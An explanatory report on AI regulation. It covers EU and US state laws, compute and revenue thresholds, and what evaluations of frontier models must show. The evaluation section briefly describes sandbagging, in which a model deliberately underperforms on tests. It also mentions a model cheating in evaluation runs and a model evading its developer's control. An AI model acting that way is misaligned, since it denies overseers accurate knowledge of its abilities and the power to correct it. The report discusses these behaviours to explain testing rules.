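# Evaluations and thresholds in AI law: who tests general-purpose models, and what follows from a failed test

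## How a legal text turns a test of a model into an obligation

Governments that regulate the most capable AI models rely on tests to find out what those models can do. Testers may ask a model to help grow a pathogen, have it try to break into a simulated company network, or try to get around its safeguards. Such a test becomes an obligation only when a law or code names the companies that must run it, or submit to it, and attaches a consequence to the outcome. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted texts that do part of this, and members of the US Congress have introduced several bills that would do more.

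### The basic terms

These texts regulate general-purpose AI models. Under the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on AI, a model counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other companies can build it into their own products. This includes the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, but not a model that only reads X-rays. US state laws cover only frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The number of operations is called the model's training compute, and engineers often give it in FLOP (floating-point operations).

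Legislators are concerned with harms that are rare and very large. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a newsletter on state legislation, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and major cyberattacks as typical cases. The EU uses the term systemic risk, which means large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The state laws use catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large damage from a frontier model.

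A model evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows the law or its own published rules. An auditor can complete a compliance audit without testing the model, for example by confirming that the developer ran every test its policy promised and that the right manager signed the result. Public debate often conflates the two. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for a range of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify models, so a proposal under that heading may involve testing a model or only reading a company's files.

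"Threshold" also has two meanings. A coverage threshold is a measurable line, such as an amount of training compute or revenue, that decides whether legal duties apply to a company or model. A risk threshold is a level of risk or dangerous capability beyond which a model needs more safeguards or may not be released. A model can be far above a coverage threshold but below every risk threshold. The AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A risk threshold in that strict sense would need estimates of both probability and severity, and training compute provides neither.

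### The five parts of a complete rule

Vehicle emissions law is an example of a complete rule. Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car, a laboratory runs the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds and measures the exhaust. The law sets a limit in milligrams of pollutant per kilometre and specifies which laboratories may run the test. If the car exceeds the limit, the manufacturer does not get approval and cannot sell it.

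A complete rule therefore answers five questions:

1. Whom does it cover?
2. What must the test measure?
3. What result is unacceptable?
4. Who does the testing?
5. What follows from a bad result?

A gap in any of the answers weakens the others. If the emissions law set no limit, the laboratory would still produce a figure, but nobody would have to act on it. If manufacturers could choose their own limit, most cars would pass.

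Legal texts on AI use numerical thresholds to set their coverage. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations of training compute, and the state laws combine 10^26 operations with a revenue threshold for the heavier duties. The texts differ on the remaining questions, and most let the developer decide at least one of them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers set the standards they are held to. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a legislative record that summarises existing law, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. The developer chooses the tests, risk thresholds and evaluators and describes them in the framework, and the state attorney general can then hold it to what it published. A developer whose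 model does alarmingly well on a test of bioweapons knowledge is therefore not in breach for that alone, but it is if its framework promised extra safeguards at that level of capability and it left them out.

The drafters left companies this discretion on purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by having companies design their own risk practices and disclose the grounds for them, while public bodies check the claims. This approach depends on the checks, which are its least developed part so far. It also takes time, and Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, said in AP's *Beyond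 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to assess and reduce the risks they find. The Act sets no threshold for unacceptable remaining risk. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code that providers can use to show compliance, each signatory defines its own criteria for acceptable risk. *Article 92* (Future of Life Institute) goes beyond SB 53 by letting the European Commission evaluate a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) adds details such as the access that a provider must grant and the independence of outside experts. It also sets the procedure for fines and lets the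 Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases. No test score triggers that measure, which requires a provisional finding that the provider has infringed the Act and a risk of serious damage.

In 2026, legislators in Illinois and California addressed who tests AI models. Illinois SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit. MultiState notes that advocates had sought this requirement in California and New York without success. California passed two laws about evaluators. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence. The official summaries of the two California laws list duties for the agency and the evaluators, but no requirement that developers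 hire an evaluator.

Of the texts so far, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a complete rule, but it is only a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9925. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's summary of pending bills, shows that it separates the compliance audit from the examination of risk. Large frontier developers would undergo a compliance audit every year. Very large ones would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization, which would continually assess how well the company limits catastrophic risk and report at least every six months. If the organization found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict it. The bill still describes the unacceptable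 result only as "imminent catastrophic risk", so the Secretary would have to judge in each case whether the evidence meets that description.

Legislators can set numerical thresholds for coverage more easily than for danger. A developer can count the operations in a training run and its accountants can report its revenue, but there is no comparable measure of how dangerous a model is. The Center for Democracy and Technology considers it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most or how they would arise. A legislator who wrote a pass mark into a statute today would be tying the law to evaluations whose own developers disagree about what the results mean.

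### Where the wording comes from

The US texts take their coverage threshold from an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The order, which President Biden issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to report on the training and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The order did not specify any test result that a company had to avoid.

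The term "risk threshold" came into use through a voluntary text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed it at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The commitments included no common threshold and no penalty, so a company that broke its promise risked only its reputation.

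SB 53, a binding law, combines the compute figure of the 2023 order with the published framework of the Seoul commitments, and makes it unlawful for a large developer to depart from its own framework. The Seoul commitments also included a promise to withhold a model whose risks stay too high, but SB 53 binds a developer to such a promise only if its framework contains one. The EU reached a similar result separately. Its member states gave the AI Act their final approval in the same week as the Seoul summit. Under the Code of Practice, which followed in July 2025, signatories set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model.

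New York brought its RAISE Act into line with California's SB 53 a few months after California enacted it, and Illinois built on both. MultiState finds the definitions, duties and enforcement of the three state laws nearly identical, apart from the Illinois audit requirement. OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis for a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism". The similarity simplifies compliance, but it also means that questions California's law leaves open tend to stay open in New York and Illinois.

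### The texts and their status

The table is current as of early December 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the starting date for New York, DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives the date of the Code, and Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives the date the Implementing Regulation took effect.

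| Text | Date | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024; amended 8 July 2026 | Binding across the EU | In force; the Commission's power to evaluate models applies from 2 August 2026 |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the Act | Published and open to providers |
| Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 | 20 July 2026 | Binding across the EU | In force since 10 August 2026 |
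| California SB 53 | September 2025 | State law | In effect since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | 9 September 2026 | State law; main duties fall on a state agency | Enacted; agency must act by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | 9 September 2026 | State law; main duties fall on auditors and a state agency | Enacted; register due by 1 January 2029, when a ban on unregistered auditors begins |
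| New York RAISE Act, as amended | December 2025; amended 2026 | State law | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed the legislature in May 2026 | State law | Most duties start 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| US executive order | 2 June 2026 | Directs federal agencies; a president can revoke it | Issued |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Signed by President Trump and the heads of six companies |
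| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | Bill | Introduced; under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Summer 2026 | Bill | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Bill | Introduced in both houses |

The federal rows are the most likely to change. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act began as a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The bill introduced in July would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan changed course on 19 November, and her new outline would let more protective state laws stand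 (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The Senate has its own proposals. A negotiators' draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse,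 and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

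## Which models and companies the laws cover

The EU and the three US states with frontier AI laws all use training compute to decide which models they regulate. The EU's threshold is one-tenth of the states' threshold, and crossing it creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest. In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer can contest only the compute count.

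### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some duties, mainly to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, among other duties. *Article 51* (European Commission) classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The article presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Act uses training compute because, according to *Recital 111* of its preamble (European Commission), it was one of the relevant approximations for what a model can do when the Act entered into force.

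*Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, points out that companies can know before training that a model will exceed the compute threshold, because they reserve computing capacity long in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, *Article 52* (European Commission) gives the provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission. A provider with a lower estimate has to keep counting, because later fine-tuning adds to the total. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training as work on the same model, so releasing a new version does not reset the count.

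A provider can use its notification to argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still being trained. Safeguards do not help the argument, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must go on assessing and reducing. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

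Providers may use this exception more often over time. The Commission reads "the most advanced models" as a standard that rises as models improve, while the threshold of 10^25 stays fixed until the Commission amends it. A model just above the threshold was close to the frontier in 2023, but a provider that releases one in late 2026 can argue with some force that it no longer matches the most advanced models. The guidelines allow for this argument because the Commission will consider how far a model's training compute exceeds the threshold.

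The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria in *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, training compute, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. Reach is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A provider can ask for a reassessment from six months after designation, but only with new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission may still designate the model and can fine the provider.

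### The lower figures in the Commission's guidelines

The guidelines add two thresholds that the Act does not contain. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

One threshold concerns whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's indicative test is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission based the figure on eight models with roughly one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. Its guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets the test but is outside the rules because it does only one narrow task, while a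 model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is covered if it is unusually capable across many tasks.

The other threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission chose a relative figure because the same change, made with the same amount of data, takes more compute on a larger model. If the company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant fixed threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The limit can therefore depend on what the company knows. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a company that knows this can use up to 10^25 operations without becoming a provider, but one that cannot estimate the total can use only a third as many.

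A company whose changes to a systemic-risk model pass the limit must notify the European Commission and take on the full set of duties. For other models, the company only has to document its own changes and the new training data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission thinks few modifications pass the limit today.

The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place a model on the EU market, whether as a download, in an app or through an interface for other software. Under the guidelines, it also applies to a model used only inside a company if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

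### The state rule: 10^26 operations and $500 million

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law can therefore cover a company that has not released anything. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model include those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) or other material modification.

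According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that also pass a revenue threshold. The law defines a "large frontier developer" as one whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that this figure includes the revenue of affiliates, so a parent company cannot avoid the threshold by putting its laboratory into a subsidiary with little income. The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a car maker with more than $500 million in car sales would qualify if it trained a frontier model.

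New York and Illinois use the same two figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

The revenue test replaced an earlier approach in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. SB 1047 also had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that was already covered, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. SB 53 sets no minimum for fine-tuning. On a literal reading, a company that downloads a model trained with 10^26 operations and makes a small but material change may itself have a frontier model, since the original training run counts towards the total. Few companies in that position have revenue of $500 million, so most would face only the lighter duties. The sponsors of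 SB 53 raised its revenue figure before it passed to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later California Assembly analysis.

South Korea also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, leaves the number to an enforcement decree, which also sets further criteria for applying the Act's safety duties. China's 2023 measures on generative AI have no compute threshold and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

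| Threshold | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations, and output in language, images or video | EU (guidelines) | The model is probably general-purpose |
| More than a third of the original model's compute | EU (guidelines) | A company that modifies a model becomes its provider |
| 10^25 operations | EU (Article 51) | Presumption of systemic risk |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | EU (Annex XIII) | Presumption of high reach, one criterion for designation |
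| 10^26 operations | California, New York, Illinois | The model is a frontier model |
| 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | California, New York, Illinois | The company is a large frontier developer, with the heavier duties |
| 10^26 operations | South Korea (enforcement decree) | Safety duties, subject to further criteria |

### A worked example

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The Commission's guidelines give this approximation for large "dense" language models, in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text:

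C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. The 6 is there because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

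This is more than three times the EU threshold and just over a third of the state threshold. In the EU, the provider must notify the Commission and, unless it rebuts the presumption of systemic risk, take on the duties that come with it. In California, the model is not a frontier model, whatever its developer's revenue. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

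The guidelines also accept an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually used. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would take about 84 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The two methods use different records, so a regulator could check one against the other.

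Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, which matters only for models close to the notification threshold. A provider could honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations, and owe no notification, when the true total was 1.15 × 10^25.

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data (text or images generated by another model) that is not public, they must count the compute used to generate it, including for samples they discarded. They can leave out evaluations, red-teaming, exploratory research that only informed staff, and the training of a "parent" model from which the new model learned. This last exclusion is important for small models.

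### The case for compute and the case against it

Legislators need a criterion that they can apply before anyone knows what a model can do. A developer plans its compute in advance and can state the total as a number of operations, which leaves much less room for dispute than a measure of capability. If coverage depended on measured capability, a company would have to evaluate its model to find out whether the law required an evaluation. The result would also depend on which tests were used and how hard the testers tried, and the company would have a reason to try less hard.

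The Commission's guidelines call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but the most suitable one at present. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, considers single-number thresholds a significant shift away from the AI Act's original technologically neutral approach. The more practical criticism is that compute is becoming a less reliable indicator of capability.

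Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r every year, the number of years until 10^25 operations achieve what once took 10^26 is:

t = ln 10 / ln r

If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, then after about 2.1 years a developer could match a model that SB 53 covers with one at the EU's threshold, far below California's. With a sixfold fall each year, this would take about 1.3 years.

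The rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, close to the threefold case. Their 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold saving could take 1.4 to 3.9 years. The sixfold case is slightly faster than this range. They measured performance by how well models predict text, and the rate for a specific dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in software, may be quite different. A regulator who set a schedule for lowering the threshold would have to guess that rate.

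Capability also depends on what happens after training. A company can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer before it replies, or by connecting it to other models and software. The compute used to teach a model to reason counts towards the thresholds, but the compute used to run it does not. Two companies could therefore offer very different capabilities even if the same amount of compute counts towards the thresholds for each of their models.

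In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, its parent. The EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the parent, so the small model may have much of the parent's ability and still fall below the threshold. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If a parent with 400 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, and they are not public, the provider must add the compute used to generate them. At two operations per parameter per token, that adds 8 × 10^23, for a total of 7.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

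In such a case the Commission can designate the small model. California has no equivalent power. Its Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, as Goodwin notes, but the legislature has to pass them. The EU rule is better designed on this point, because compute works best as a first filter, with some way to add the models it misses.

### Covering companies instead of models

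Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying the law to large AI developers and giving much less weight to the properties of their models. The law might cover a company once its annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passed a certain amount. They point to banking and insurance, where US law regulates the firm because its products change too quickly for rules on each one.

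Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that compute is a poor trigger for regulation. Powerful AI systems combine several models with other software, so the compute behind any one model is a less and less useful measure of the whole system. Compute also gets cheaper, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will in time cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier. This was a common criticism of SB 1047, and its sponsors added the $100 million cost test in response. A regulator with the power to update the criteria could help, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to find the task difficult.

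Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some serious risks do not come from any particular model. A developer may fail to protect its research secrets, or an employee may sabotage the company's safety-critical systems. A law that applies to companies can address such failures directly. It would also not burden small firms, since only five to ten US companies develop frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks, and those few companies hold most of the information.

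A spending threshold also has weaknesses, some of which it shares with a compute threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $56 million in two years, even at constant chip prices. A small company could then build a model as capable as those that prompted the law without being covered by it. Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that the large developers will have reached that level first, so regulators will already know what to expect. That helps if the law is meant to inform regulators, but much less if it is meant to require safeguards, because the small company would not have to install them.

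Spending is also harder to define than operations. Accountants would have to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research, and a company that spends heavily on advertising algorithms might exceed the threshold without training a frontier model. A company-level trigger also does not determine which of a developer's models need testing, so the law still needs a model-level measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept such measures for particular requirements.

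SB 53 already combines the two approaches, using compute to identify the model and revenue to identify the company. The revenue test is the weaker one, because a well-funded laboratory with no product could train a frontier model and escape most of the duties. A framework that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in June would close this gap. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Only revenue from AI counts, so the car maker would not be covered unless its AI research budget passed the $1 billion threshold. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces as it implements SB 53.

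### The dispute over the EU figure

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Calls to change the threshold began before the rules on general-purpose models applied on 2 August 2025. In July 2025, experts who had helped draft the risk chapters of the Code of Practice urged the Commission to raise it, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. He named Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, as a supporter of a revision.

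In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 floating-point operations within months. The Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the AI Act in July, did not change the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

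Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose, and a single number cannot serve both of the purposes proposed for it for long. If the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, it should rise as the leading developers use more compute. But it should fall if the aim is to cover every model that can do a particular kind of harm, because efficiency gains let developers build such models with less compute.

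Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would align it with the US states and spare many providers a notification. The 400-billion-parameter model in the worked example would no longer fall under the presumption, and the Commission would have to designate any such model it still considered dangerous. The February note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the Commission's lower-priority work for 2026.

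## What the texts require of an evaluation, and what an evaluation can show

If a provider does not rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk, a single clause in *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires it to evaluate its model. The provider must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The clause names no particular test or score, and adversarial testing is the only method it mentions.

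An evaluation cannot easily be both "standardised" and "state of the art". Laboratories need a fixed protocol to compare results across models and years, and specialists take time to agree on one. Researchers keep publishing better tests, and developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on the questions in older ones. A provider may therefore have to choose between an established protocol that has fallen behind the state of the art and a newer method that no standard covers yet.

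### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) expands this clause into 40 pages of commitments on safety and security. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Each signatory must also look for other systemic risks specific to its model.

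**Timing.** During development, a signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute or an increase in users. These tests can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's quality rules. The signatory must complete a full assessment before release and repeat it when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for releasing the model no longer holds, for example after further training, a serious incident or a marked improvement in evaluation methods. If the reason is its own change to the model, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. For its most capable models, it must also update its report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these rules, at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

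**Rigour.** The full assessment must have three qualities, which the Code borrows from the experimental sciences:

- *Internal validity* means that the result is accurate for the setting in which the testers obtained it. They might use large enough samples, repeat the test under different conditions, keep test questions out of the training data and read the model's step-by-step records.
- *External validity* means that the result is a usable guide to behaviour outside the test. Testers can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one.
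- *Reproducibility* means that other researchers can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Signatories must also include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour nobody predicted. They can choose their other methods, such as question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

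**Elicitation.** A model often does poorly on a test because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too little time. Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out its full ability, for instance by writing better prompts, connecting it to software tools, letting it reason for longer or fine-tuning it. The Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which must at minimum match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the way customers are likely to use it. For example, a signatory worried about a criminal group with good programmers must do more than type questions into a chat window. Testers must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

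Developers already report some of this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the disclosures of eight companies, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud, with the Code's elicitation rules. The practices it records include flexible limits on the length of a model's output in cyber tests, and biological and chemical tests that give the model five attempts at each task. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five (1 − 0.8^5), so it would look much less capable if a company reported only single attempts.

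**Resources.** The testing team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. As qualifications, the Code suggests a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. The team must have enough computing power, staff and access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days an appropriate minimum for testing most risks with most methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with exceptions.

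**Documentation.** The signatory must give the AI Office all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how it ran and scored each evaluation and elicited the model's capabilities. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any single record that materially affects the assessment. The AI Office can ask for more. Five samples will often be too few to find a problem. If a model cheats in one run out of ten, five random samples have a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of containing no cheating.

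The Code relaxes some of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must also know of no other reason to expect more risk. The exemption spares companies from repeating work on minor models, but it also gives them a reason to want low scores. Its reliability therefore depends largely on whether the provider properly elicits the model's capabilities when running the benchmarks.

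The drafters wrote the systemic-risk duties expecting them to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, as they explain in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. A large developer can spare a qualified team for a month, but if tens of models now pass 10^25 operations, some will come from companies that would find this a heavy burden. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports, and they can ask the AI Office for support with some duties.

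### What the state laws require

California has much less detailed requirements for method. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of topics, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a copy of the statute. The topics include how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice.

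The developer chooses its own tests, and they can be weak. Suppose a company's framework says that it will ask the model 50 multiple-choice questions on virology before each release, and that management will conduct a review if the model answers more than 45 correctly. Most biosecurity specialists would consider this test far too weak, but the company would still have described how it assesses that risk. It would be in breach if it skipped the test, but not for choosing a poor one. A more careful company that promised a three-month laboratory study could be penalized for finishing it late. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the framework general.

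A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. According to Goodwin, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of third parties. The developer can include this summary in the system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

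New York and Illinois also require frameworks and transparency reports, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same phrase about how a developer "approaches" each topic. Its framework duty begins on 1 January 2028. Illinois also requires the summaries in machine-readable form, which should make companies' claims easier to compare. A large developer must send a state agency a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets.

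The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk affects which tests are informative. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A model's score on a quiz with answers from standard textbooks therefore shows little about this risk. An uplift study would show more, because it measures what the model adds to the sources people already have. The Illinois General Assembly does not prescribe either kind of test.

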